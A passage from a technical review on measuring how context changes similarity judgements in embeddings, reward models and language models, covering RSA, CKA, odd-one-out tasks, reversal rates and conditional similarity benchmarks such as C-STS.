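The rewording changed the ranking even though the question was the same. The size of that change is the *paraphrase baseline*, and only a larger change counts as an effect of context. If the tone instruction had also given 0.89, there would be no evidence that the model had responded to the new criterion. A single paraphrase may be unusual, so a real study needs several for each context.

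RSA misses some changes. If a context raises every similarity by the same amount, the ranks don't change, so ρ stays at 1. It also stays at 1 if the context only rotates the embeddings. The matrix can also change when the information a readout can recover has not. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) describe four artificial neurons that encode directions around a circle. Turning all four preferred directions by 45 degrees raises the cosine between the neurons' responses to two directions at right angles from 0 to 0.5, but a suitably adjusted readout still recovers every direction perfectly. They add that the choice of test items can hide or exaggerate such a difference.

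### Choosing the paraphrases

A paraphrase has to keep the meaning, and its wording should differ from the original about as much as the new context's does. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) checked the first requirement in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, which studies models that rate a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5 based on its movements. They reworded the task while keeping the movements the same, had three language models check each rewording, and discarded it if any of the three rejected it. In a sample of 210, this filter caught 24 of the 25 rewordings that people thought had changed the meaning, but also discarded 17 that people had accepted.

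The second requirement affects the size of the baseline. When the rewordings only replaced words with synonyms, GPT-5.1 gave both a failing and a passing score to the same movements in 15% of cases. This rose to 20% when the sentence structure changed, and to 30% when the rewording described a goal instead of an action, or the reverse. Most models followed this pattern, though Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 59% with synonyms to 52% with the other two kinds of rewording. A baseline built from synonyms would therefore usually be too small for a context change that rewrites the whole prompt.

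*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) filtered its paraphrases by embedding similarity. This may remove the rewordings that trained models treat as different, which would make the baseline look better than it is.

When a model reads several items at once, their order can also affect the result. A language model choosing between two replies may favour the first one, so the experimenter should run both orders and average the results. A reward model that scores each reply alone doesn't have this problem.

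### Sampling noise

The pairs in a similarity matrix are not independent, because each item appears in n − 1 of them. A permutation test handles this by shuffling the item labels instead of the pairs. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* describes a standard version, which shuffles the labels 1,000 times and counts a correlation as significant if it exceeds 95% of those obtained with shuffled labels. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) uses 10,000 shuffles for the 28 pairings of eight people, where each person appears in seven pairs.

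Four replies can be labelled in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation has a 1 in 24 chance of arising from shuffling the labels. Treating the six pairs of replies as independent would give 720 orderings and understate that chance as 1 in 720.

But this test only detects whether two matrices are related *at all*, and matrices from two contexts nearly always are. Testing for an effect of context means comparing the correlation under the new criterion with the correlation under a paraphrase. A researcher can draw new samples of items, recompute both correlations each time, and see how much the gap varies. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) estimates the variability of RSA correlations from 5,000 random draws of 90% of the images. Draws that large overlap heavily, so they understate the uncertainty. For a simple average, the spread would be about a third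 of what it should be.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let the rows of X be the embeddings of n items in one context, and the rows of Y their embeddings in another. After subtracting each column's average,

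CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is again the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine between two tables, each holding the dot products of all the items in one context. It runs from 0 to 1.

CKA is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling but is affected when one direction stretches more than another, so it is suitable for detecting changes in feature weights. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, so it would miss a change that only reweighted features. But CKA is also affected by the stretches in Cain's experiments, which changed no prediction. Running both contexts through one network reduces this problem because any arbitrary stretch is the same both times, but the stretch can still make a real change look larger or smaller than it is.

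CKA can largely miss a change in how much one feature matters. Suppose four replies cover every combination of warm or cold and long or short, and each context weights warmth and length as in a weighted distance. CKA between two contexts is then the cosine between their weight vectors. If the weights on warmth and length change from (3, 1) to (1, 3), CKA is 0.60. If they change from (10, 1) to (10, 3), the weight on length triples, but CKA is 0.98 and rank-based RSA is exactly 1, because the pairs of replies keep the same order of similarity.

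Features that vary a lot dominate both RSA and CKA. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a related problem in small networks that each learned to output two features, one harder than the other. RSA should have given the highest similarity scores to networks that output the same two features, but the comparison was distorted because networks represented some features more strongly than others. Repeating a feature across several coordinates also increases its influence, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that this duplication alone can push CKA towards zero.

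High scores need checking too. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for random data when embeddings have many more entries than there are items. Under an approximation they cite, two unrelated sets of N embeddings, where each embedding has p random entries, have a CKA of about p/(p + N + 1). With 100 items and 4,096 entries, that is 0.98, the same as in the example above. They recommend a debiased version, which stays near 0 for unrelated data, and a control with shuffled items. With one kind of brain recording, shuffling didn't change ordinary CKA.

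CKA is also sensitive to outliers. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) cites a demonstration that moving one item far enough can reduce the CKA of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero. Spearman's correlation is less sensitive to them, since moving one item among 100 affects only 2% of the pairs and can change their ranks only by a limited amount.

### Odd-one-out choices

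In an *odd-one-out task*, a person or model picks the least similar of three items. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) computed the cosine similarity of each pair of a network's image embeddings and took the image outside the closest pair as the network's choice. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triples in which this choice matches a person's. Guessing would give 33%. Because people often disagree, the highest achievable accuracy was about 67%, estimated from 25 answers to each of 1,000 triples.

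A model's accuracy can stay the same while its choices change. For example, it might match people on 60% of triples in each of two contexts, but on different triples. Comparing the model's own choices across contexts detects such changes. The four replies in the earlier example form four triples. Rewording the length instruction changes the odd one out in one of them, and switching to tone changes it in all four. The measure is coarse, though, because the two less similar pairs in a triple can swap ranks without affecting the choice.

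The third item also acts as a small comparison set. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people pair them across many different third images. This averages out the effect that Tversky was looking for. To find it, a researcher has to keep the triples separate. Suppose someone picks C as the odd one out of A, B and C, then B out of A, B and D, and then D out of A, C and D. The first choice makes A–B closer than A–C, the second makes A–D closer than A–B, and the third makes A–C closer than A–D. No fixed similarity matrix can satisfy all three. If such loops persist when the person repeats the task, they are not just noise, and the third item must be changing the similarities.

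Mahner and colleagues also point out that a single score shows how much agreement there is but not which features produce it. They fitted separate sets of dimensions to the choices of people and of an image classifier, then had raters label them. The human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, while the classifier had more dimensions that concerned appearance. The same method could compare one model's choices in two contexts and show which features had more influence in the second.

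### Asymmetry

Asymmetry is the similarity of a to b minus the similarity of b to a. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so this difference is always zero, and cosine cannot detect the effect Tversky found with countries. To measure asymmetry, a researcher has to ask a person or a language model how similar a is to b, and how similar b is to a.

Reversing a similarity question changes both which item is the subject and which is mentioned first. "How similar is North Korea to China?" mentions North Korea first, while "Compared with China, how similar is North Korea?" mentions it second but keeps it as the subject. If the rating is the same for these two questions but changes when China becomes the subject, the direction of comparison is responsible. If the rating instead changes with the order of mention, the result is a wording effect.

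Positive and negative asymmetries cancel when averaged, unless the researcher uses a predicted direction to set their signs. Tversky, for example, predicted that people judge two items as more similar when the more prominent one comes second. Averaging absolute values prevents cancelling, but noise alone then produces a positive average, so the researcher needs repeated answers to the same question as a baseline.

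### Layers and token positions

Inputs that are similar in one layer of a network can be dissimilar in another. Among the image classifiers that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested, those trained with the standard loss matched human choices better at the output layer than at the layer before it. With other losses, the earlier layer was often better. Reporting only the layer with the largest change would exaggerate the effect of context. It is safer to choose the layer using one set of items and measure the change on another.

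Reading hidden states at the wrong token can completely hide an effect of context. Most language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. If the instruction "compare them on tone" comes after two replies, the hidden states inside the replies are the same as they would be for "compare them on length". The researcher has to put the criterion before the replies or read the hidden state at a token after the criterion. Hidden states at these later tokens also encode the wording of the instruction, which all the items share, and this can raise every cosine similarity.

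### Reversals in reward models

For a reward model, the most direct measure is the share of preference pairs whose order reverses. Take m pairs of responses, and let Δᵢ be the score of the first response in pair i minus the score of the second under the original prompt. Let Δᵢ′ be the same difference under the new prompt. Then

reversal rate = (number of pairs in which Δᵢ and Δᵢ′ have opposite signs) / m

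The effect of context is the reversal rate for a real change of prompt minus the rate for a paraphrase. If 30% of pairs reverse when the prompt changes and 12% reverse when it is paraphrased, the effect is 18 percentage points. A prompt that calls for different qualities should reverse some pairs, so the researcher also needs to know which pairs should reverse.

A fall in accuracy is a poor substitute for the rate at which pairs reverse, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found that paraphrasing lowered a standard reward model's accuracy on chat pairs by 5 points. That could mean that 5% of pairs reversed, all from right to wrong, or that 25% did, with 15% going from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right. They paraphrased the responses as well as the prompt, whereas a baseline for the effect of context should leave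 the responses unchanged.

The number of paraphrases also affects how often contradictions appear. Jeung and colleagues report that when GPT-5.1 was tested with synonyms, at least two rewordings gave contradictory scores in 15% of cases, while a single rewording contradicted the original in 4%. If each of nine rewordings had an independent 5% chance of causing a reversal, 37% of cases would show at least one. Only the rate per rewording is comparable with a single change of context.

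Zhou and Li's benchmark includes both comparisons. Each case has four responses, a prompt suited to each, and two paraphrases of every prompt. They count a model as consistent only if it ranks the four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt. Among reward models with a scalar head, the one with the highest pairwise accuracy (70%) was consistent 58% of the time. A much larger language model that ranked all four responses at once had almost the same accuracy but was consistent only 16% of the time. One swap among the six pairs is enough to make a ranking inconsistent, so these figures are not reversal rates.

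A reward model can give stable results because it hardly uses the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that, in tests on mathematics problems, deleting the question disturbed a reward model's ranking of solutions less than the other changes to the input did. A model that hardly uses the prompt will do well on any paraphrase test, so a low paraphrase baseline is informative only if the model responds more strongly to real changes of context.

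### Similarity, order and margin

A context can change the similarity matrix, the order of the rewards or the size of the margin between them, and none of these changes implies the others. An example with two responses, each with a hidden state of two numbers, is enough to show this. The scalar head is (1, 0), so each response's reward is the first number in its hidden state.

| Context | Hidden state of A | Hidden state of B | Cosine | Rewards of A and B | Size of margin |
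|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| Only the similarity changes | (2, 1) | (1, −2) | 0 | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| Only the order changes | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 0.8 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Only the margin changes | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | 0.8 | 6 and 3 | 3 |

Neither RSA nor CKA would detect the reversal in the third row if it came from swapping the two numbers in every hidden state, because the swap is a reflection of the space and reflections don't affect either measure. The head doesn't change, so the reward would then depend on the other feature. Conversely, a similarity matrix would show a large effect of context in the second row, although the model's preference is exactly the same.

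The reversal rate doesn't count the change in the last row, where A's chance of winning rises from 73% to 95%. It also counts all reversals equally, whatever their size. A lead of 0.1 that becomes a deficit of 0.1 counts as a reversal, although the chance of winning only moves from 52% to 48%. A lead that falls from 3 to 0.2 doesn't count, although the chance drops from 95% to 55%. The change in each margin is therefore also worth reporting, with its own paraphrase baseline.

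## Can embeddings reproduce human similarity judgements that change with context?

Embeddings can reproduce some of the ways human similarity judgements change with context, if the calculation takes the context into account. A model that gives each input a fixed embedding and compares embeddings with a fixed formula has only one similarity for each pair. That number may fit people's judgements in one context, or their average over many, but it can't change when the judgements do. Researchers have introduced context through the text a model learns from, the formula that compares two embeddings, and the input the model encodes.

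### Training on text about one subject

A word embedding model places two words close together if they tend to appear among the same other words, so its similarities depend on the text it learns from. In writing about wildlife, *horse* appears near *deer* and *zebra*, while in a history of transport it appears near *carriage* and *tram*. A model trained on all kinds of text blends these two patterns of use.

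In *Context Matters*, Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2022) trained separate word embeddings on text about nature and text about transport, then compared both with people's similarity ratings for animals and for vehicles. The context here is the data source, though the data is running text rather than labelled comparisons. Restricting the text to the relevant subject greatly improved predictions of both similarity ratings and ratings of features such as size.

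The nature embeddings matched the ratings of animals better, and the transport embeddings matched the ratings of vehicles better. An overall difference in quality, such as from more or better training text, can't explain this double dissociation, because it would have made one set better at both tasks.

But the compared items changed along with the context. One set of ratings concerned animals and the other vehicles, so no pair was rated in both contexts. The dissociation suggests that relevant text produces feature weights closer to those people use for that category. Testing whether embeddings reproduce a change in similarity would require the same pairs in both contexts. For example, people could compare a horse with a deer and with a bicycle, first while thinking about wildlife and then about ways to travel. Researchers could then check whether switching embeddings reproduced the shift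 in ratings.

The method also needs a separate model for every context, and someone has to choose the contexts in advance. Later text encoders read whole sentences, so the surrounding words can affect an embedding without retraining.

### One transformation for every context

A cheaper way to adjust feature weights is to leave the model alone and learn only a transformation of its embeddings. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, did this for images, using 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made among pictures of 1,854 objects. They replaced each embedding x with Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector, and defined the similarity Sᵢⱼ of two images as the dot product of their transformed embeddings. The probability that image k is the odd one out of i, j and k is then

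P(k) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

Training adjusts W and b to make the human choices as probable as possible.

If we ignore b, the new similarity is xᵢᵀWᵀWxⱼ. WᵀW therefore contains feature weights, like the matrix G in Cain's experiments, but here the weights come from people's choices.

The first version of the method penalised only the size of the entries in W. It matched human judgements well but disrupted the finer structure of the space. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested it on a version of CLIP's embeddings of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Only 12.2% of the photographs kept the same nearest neighbour after the transformation. Models using the transformed embeddings also became worse at learning new categories from a few examples and at spotting anomalies.

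This damage occurred because each triplet contained three randomly selected objects, so people's choices mostly reflected broad categories. Nobody needs to consider the dog's breed when comparing a terrier, a hammer and a cake, so training on such choices does little to make W preserve differences between breeds. To prevent the damage, the researchers added a penalty that pulls W towards a multiple of the identity matrix and a second loss that keeps each image's similarities to other images close to their original values. With both, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour. The new embeddings matched human judgements only slightly less well than the first version's, and they performed better than the original embeddings on the practical tasks.

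Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned whole image models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They fitted a transformation to the human choices, used the resulting model to label a much bigger set of triplets, and trained other models on those labels. They also collected new human judgements at different levels of detail. On triplets from broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority human choice 36% to 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned models 66% to 69%. On triplets that required finer distinctions within one category, the original models matched it 46% to 63% of the time, and the fine-tuned models 59% to 63%.

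Matching human judgements on both broad and fine triplets doesn't show that an embedding is sensitive to context. The two kinds of triplet depend on different features, but they also contain different images, so a fixed space can fit both. For example, it can keep all dogs far from all fish and still keep terriers closer to each other than to greyhounds.

A static transformation can't represent a change of context, however much data is used to fit it. Suppose people pick the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. They pick the canoe when they also see a picture of a deer, and the dog when they also see a picture of a ship. A fixed S ranks the three pairs in one order, so it picks the same odd one out in both contexts. If the two contexts are equally common and everyone follows this pattern, no choice of W can be right more than half the time. Replacing W with a deep network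 wouldn't help if the network processed each image separately and never received the context.

### A context image that sets the weights

In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) let the matrix of feature weights depend on the context. They used ImageNet-HSJ, a collection of human similarity judgements that Roads and Love published in 2021. Each participant saw nine photographs in a grid and selected the two most similar to the central one, called the query.

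Born and colleagues converted each of these trials into six odd-one-out problems. Each problem contains the two photographs that the participant selected and one of the six they did not, which is the correct answer. The query, which was part of the original comparison set, serves as the context image. After removing problems in which two of the three photographs belonged to the same ImageNet class, they had about a million problems for training and 125,710 for the final test.

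Their model first applies a static transformation and scales the result to length 1:

x̃ᵢ = (Wxᵢ + b) / ‖Wxᵢ + b‖

It then computes the similarity of images i and j, given the context image c, as

s(i, j | c) = x̃ᵢᵀ A(c) x̃ⱼ, where A(c) = B(c)ᵀB(c)

If A(c) were the identity matrix, s would be the ordinary cosine. A single linear layer computes B(c) from the embedding of the context image. B(c) has 768 columns, one for each entry of an embedding, but only 16 or 32 rows, so each context image selects and weights at most 32 of 768 directions, and differences along the other directions do not affect s. Training fits W, b and the linear layer to the human answers, with penalties for moving W or A(c) far from the identity.

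One example in the paper compares a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without a context image, the model pairs the canoe with the cart, making the dog the odd one out. With a deer as the context image, the human answer was the canoe, and the context-sensitive model also chose it. To see how this can happen, suppose the embeddings record two invented features, animal and vehicle content, with (1, 0) for the dog, (0, 1) for the canoe and (0.6, 0.8) for the cart, and A(c) contains just one weight for each feature.

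| Weights (animal, vehicle) | Dog–cart | Canoe–cart | Dog–canoe | Likeliest odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | Dog, 44% |
| (2, 1) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Canoe, 51% |

The answer changes once the animal weight exceeds 4/3 of the vehicle weight. The photographs' embeddings do not change, as in Nosofsky's model. Unlike Nosofsky's attention weights, which apply to fixed dimensions, A(c) can weight any direction in the space.

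Born and colleagues tested three image models, each in its original form and in the human-aligned form from the earlier fine-tuning project. As baselines for the full model, they used the untransformed embeddings and the static transformation alone.

| Image model | Untransformed | Static transformation | With context image | Gain from context, in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
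| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 6.7 | 11% |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% | 8.9 | 15% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% | 10.0 | 17% |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% | 9.0 | 15% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% | 7.9 | 17% |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% | 8.7 | 15% |

The paper claims a relative improvement of up to 15% over a context-insensitive model, though two of the original models improved slightly more, by 17%. The absolute gain is between 6.7 and 10 percentage points. A separate bootstrap analysis in the paper gives gains of 7.9 to 9.2 points, which don't quite match the accuracies above, but every 95% interval is far from zero.

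In the human-aligned models, a further static transformation added only 0.6 to 2.4 points, while the context image added about 9. One would expect this if a fixed similarity measure had nearly reached its limit on these problems and the context supplied information that no fixed measure could.

However, the way the researchers built the odd-one-out problems leaves room for a less interesting explanation. Participants chose two photographs that resembled the query, not an odd one out, and those two need not resemble each other. For example, someone shown a horse-drawn cart as the query might select a horse and a wagon. Born and colleagues acknowledge that converting these choices into odd-one-out problems assumes the two selected photographs are more similar to each other than to the rest.

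The algebra shows why this matters. Suppose the linear layer copies the context image's embedding x(c) into one row of B(c) and fills the other rows with zeros, which a linear layer can easily do. Then

s(i, j | c) = (x(c) · x̃ᵢ)(x(c) · x̃ⱼ)

If the three photographs have similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 to the context image, the products for the three pairs are 0.30, 0.06 and 0.05, and the model leaves out the third photograph. Whenever the similarities are positive, it leaves out the photograph least like the context image. This is the original task that the participants performed. Mathematically, the model still changes the feature weights, but it puts all the weight on resemblance to the context image.

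The evaluation lacks a baseline model that drops the photograph least similar to the context image. If that model also reached 68%, we could infer little from the gain about how context changes the similarity between the photographs themselves. The horse-cart example fits both explanations, because the canoe is also the least deer-like of the three. A second useful control would supply the wrong context image, to separate the effect of context from that of the linear layer's many extra parameters.

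In the model, the similarity of two photographs depends on the context image but not on the third photograph in the triplet, so the model couldn't reproduce a result like Tversky's with Austria if that result depended on the third option. The modelled similarity is also symmetric, because A(c) is symmetric. Only one participant answered each problem, so some of the remaining errors probably reflect disagreement between people.

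### Stating the criterion in words

Viewers shown a picture of a deer have to work out which features matter, but a stated criterion can specify them. In 2017, Andreas Veit, Serge Belongie and Theofanis Karaletsos introduced *conditional similarity networks*, which use such criteria in an image embedding model. The network computes one embedding for each image and learns a mask for each criterion, such as the type of a shoe or the height of its heel. Multiplying the embedding by the mask, entry by entry, sets how much each entry counts in the distance between images. But the network has masks only for the criteria in its training data.

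Text can specify almost any criterion for similarity. In *conditional semantic textual similarity* (C-STS), which Ameet Deshpande and colleagues introduced in 2023, a person or model rates from 1 to 5 how similar two sentences are in a stated respect. The dataset has 18,908 ratings. Each pair of sentences appears with two conditions, one meant to produce a high rating and the other a low one. For instance, one sentence describes a woman in an orange dress about to serve at tennis, and the other a girl in a grey uniform playing tennis. Their similarity is rated 1 for the colour of the dress and 5 for the name of the game.

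This design tests a change of context more directly than the animal and vehicle ratings did, because the criterion changes while the sentences stay the same. Albayrakoglu (2026) proposes another kind of criterion in *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)*, which compares two documents after removing what they share with a third. So far, the method has only a synthetic demonstration.

The C-STS ratings proved unreliable. For *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (Tu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), four trained annotators rated the 2,834 validation examples again. The new ratings differed from the old ones in 55% of cases, and the annotators rejected 214 examples because the condition made no sense for the sentences. The following examples show the main kinds of disagreement.

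| Condition | Sentences | Old rating | New rating | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Two descriptions of a single tennis player | 3 | 5 | Numbers are equal or unequal, which fits a five-point scale badly |
| The table | A dining table and a coffee table | 1 | 3 | The condition doesn't say what about the table |
| Room type | A toilet in a stall, and a bathroom | 2 | 4 | Raters differ in how much they infer |
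| Colour of animal | A hissing cat, and a black cat | 2 | Invalid | The first sentence gives no colour |

The 55% includes more than errors, because Tu and colleagues added rules that the first annotators didn't have, such as allowing only 1, 3 or 5 when the answer is either the same or different. Someone who rated two people and three people as fairly similar, because the numbers are close, had not broken any rule at the time. Even when annotators are told which respect to compare, the similarity isn't fully determined, because they still have to decide how to compare the values.

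Across the validation set, the old and new ratings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.49, so a model that reproduced the new ratings perfectly would score 0.49 against the old ones. Earlier models had generally scored below 0.5 on this dataset, and their low scores may have come partly from the ratings themselves.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, used language models to clean the training data as well. They had GPT-4o rewrite unclear conditions, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate each example, and averaged the two ratings with the original human one. When they checked 300 examples by hand, they judged 23% of the original ratings inaccurate. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 55%, which counts every rating that changed.

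Training on the cleaned data raised a model's correlation with human ratings from 0.685 to 0.739, an absolute gain of 0.054 that the paper reports as a 5.4% improvement. Part of this gain comes from rewriting the conditions in the test set. When both models were tested on the same rewritten set, the gain was 0.0425.

### Encoding the criterion

One way to make an embedding reflect a stated criterion is to turn the criterion into a question. Tu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer a question such as "What is the color of animal?" for each of two sentences, then embedded the two short answers and took their cosine. These cosines had a correlation of 0.55 with the new ratings, compared with 0.49 for the original human ratings. The method removes everything in the sentences that is unrelated to the condition, but it still depends on the weights in the answer embeddings. For example, when asked about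 the presence of meat, GPT-3.5 gave the answers "No meat" and "Meat included". These have opposite meanings but similar embeddings, presumably because both are about meat.

*CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) does not use an intermediate answer. Although the name stands for condition-aware sentence embeddings, the model embeds the condition, and the instruction before it contains the sentence. For the tennis players, the encoder processes "color of the dress" twice, once after each sentence. Each sentence changes the phrase's embedding through the encoder's attention layers, and CASE compares the two embeddings.

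The phrase is the same both times, which raises the cosine without helping to distinguish orange from grey. CASE therefore also embeds the condition with no sentence in the instruction and subtracts the result:

v(s, c) = f(c; s) − f(c; no sentence)

where f(c; s) is the embedding of condition c after sentence s. A small network then compresses v from 4,096 numbers to 512. The researchers train this network to make the cosine between two compressed embeddings match the similarity rating, and leave the encoder unchanged.

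Using the encoder NV-Embed-v2, they compared each step by its Spearman correlation with the ratings.

| What the cosine compares | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| The sentence, given the condition | 0.22 |
| The condition, given the sentence | 0.34 |
| The same, after subtracting the condition alone | 0.38 |
| The same, after a trained linear projection | 0.74 |
| The same, after a trained non-linear projection | 0.75 |

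Encoding the condition worked better than encoding the sentence in all the newer encoders tested. A sentence about a tennis player mentions the court, the racket and the pose as well as the dress, and all of these affect its embedding whatever the condition is. Subtracting the condition usually helped too, but it lowered the correlation from 0.22 to 0.17 when NV-Embed-v2 encoded the sentence.

Most of the improvement came from the trained projection, and with this encoder a linear projection did almost as well as a non-linear one. A linear projection is static, like W, so it can't represent a change of context by itself. It works here because the criterion has already affected the embeddings before projection. The relevant differences were present in the frozen embeddings, but plain cosine similarity gave them too little weight. With the much smaller encoder SimCSE-base, the linear projection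 reached only 0.42 and the non-linear one 0.62, so linear reweighting isn't always enough.

Training the encoder itself can improve scores further. Another encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, scored 0.25 with its original embeddings, 0.72 with a trained projection and 0.80 after fine-tuning on the C-STS data. Fine-tuning took more than four hours on two large processors, while training a projection took less than a minute on one.

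These scores should be read with some caution because Zhang and colleagues tested on their own cleaned version of the data. GPT-4o and Claude helped produce its ratings, so part of the agreement may be between one language model and another.

The published examples below show what the projection changes. In each pair, the first condition has a rating of 1 and the second a rating of 5.

| Sentences about | Cosine with no condition | Condition | Rating | Cosine before projection | Cosine after projection |
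|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis players | 0.50 | Colour of the dress | 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | | Name of the game | 5 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Skiers | 0.63 | Number of people | 1 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | | Type of job | 5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| People at a beach | 0.40 | Type of hobby | 1 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| | | Type of location | 5 | 0.48 | 0.86 |

Before the projection, adding a condition changed the similarity of the tennis players from 0.50 to either 0.47 or 0.62. Rewording the condition might be enough to cause the fall of 0.03, and in the other two pairs both conditions raised the similarity. The cosine with no condition is also a poor reference point, because it compares embeddings of the sentences, while the others compare embeddings of the condition. The gap between the two conditions is more informative. For the tennis players, the projection widened it from 0.15 to 0.71. For the people at the beach,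 it widened from 0.04 to 0.37, although the projection also moved their similarity in hobbies slightly in the wrong direction.

A correlation over the whole test set measures this gap only indirectly, because it pools different sentences and conditions. A model can raise its score by learning which conditions usually have high ratings. A more direct measure would be the share of sentence pairs for which the model's similarity score is higher under the condition that people rated higher, with several wordings of each condition as a paraphrase baseline.

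## Does the prompt change which concepts a language model treats as similar?

A prompt can change which concepts are close together in a language model's hidden states. The size of the change depends on the prompt's content, the model and the part of the network examined.

Researchers can also ask a model how similar two things are. Its answer can differ from the similarity measured in its internal representations, because the answer also depends on how the model handles the question and the rating scale. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares both kinds of similarity with people's choices. In the few examples it lists, people sometimes grouped words by association, such as *cat* with *meow*, while models more often grouped them by type, such as *cat* with *rat*.

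### What models say when asked

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, asked whether similarity depends on the task used to measure it. They estimated the similarities among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians from three tasks: listing the features of each thing and checking which of the others shared them, choosing which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The concepts are the same in all three, so the task acts as a context, which a language model receives through the prompt.

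The human data came from Belgian students answering in Dutch and American online workers answering in English. The table shows how much of the variation in one task's distances can be explained by another task's distances.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and word choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and pair ratings | 84% | Under 50% |
| Word choices and pair ratings | 72% | Under 50% |

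Suresh and colleagues conclude that people have a stable core of concepts and that language models may not. But most of GPT-3's inconsistency comes from the pair ratings, and the results of its other two tasks agreed with each other as well as the least consistent human pair did. Its pair ratings also matched people's judgements worst, accounting for 14% to 51% of the variation, against 69% to 89% for the other two tasks, so GPT-3 may just have been bad at using a seven-point scale.

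The choice of concepts also makes agreement between tasks more likely. Of the 435 pairs, 225 consist of an animal and a tool, so any two tasks that separate animals from tools will largely agree. A context is more likely to change similarities within a category, such as whether a turtle is closer to a crocodile or a toad, but the human word choices and pair ratings showed little structure within categories.

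Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, tested eight models for the asymmetry that Tversky had found with 21 pairs of countries. They tested each model with three prompt wordings at four temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are, for a total of 96 settings. A setting counted as humanlike if ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first, and if this difference disappeared when one prompt asked for ratings in both orders.

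The paper's text reports nine such settings, but its table lists eight, across five models. Its conclusion mentions only Llama 3 8B and GPT-4, the two models whose ratings for the two directions were exactly equal when one prompt asked for both.

Even that is weak evidence, because about five of the 96 settings would pass the first test by chance at the 5% level if no model had any asymmetry. The smallest p-value in the table is 0.017, and a simple correction for 96 tests would require one below about 0.0005. Three of the eight settings also used the wording "how similar are A and B", which doesn't make either country the subject of the comparison, so they can only show an effect of which country the prompt mentions first.

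Neither study appears to have been directly repeated on models from 2025 or 2026. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites the variation between tasks as an established difference between people and language models, but the evidence for it still comes from GPT-3 and other models from that time. There is some reason to expect newer models to be more consistent. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3 rated 766 words on ten aspects of meaning, and the resulting similarities matched people's better than GPT-3.5's did. If poor ratings caused most of GPT-3's inconsistency, better ratings should reduce it. But the 2026 study used only one task, so it can't show whether newer models are consistent across tasks.

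### Redefining the week

In *Context is King*, David and Fomin (2026) used hidden states, which avoid the problem of rating scales, to test whether a prompt can override similarities that a model learned in training. Without special instructions, a language model's hidden states for the days of the week form a rough ring, with Monday near Tuesday and Sunday. David and Fomin told models that the normal order no longer applied and gave them a scrambled one.

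Suppose the new week runs Wednesday, Monday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday, Sunday, Thursday, and then starts again. If i and j are the positions of two days in a week, the number of steps between them is

T(i, j) = min(|i − j|, 7 − |i − j|)

Tuesday and Friday are three steps apart in the normal week but one step apart in this one. If the model's similarities follow the new week, the hidden states for Tuesday and Friday should move closer together.

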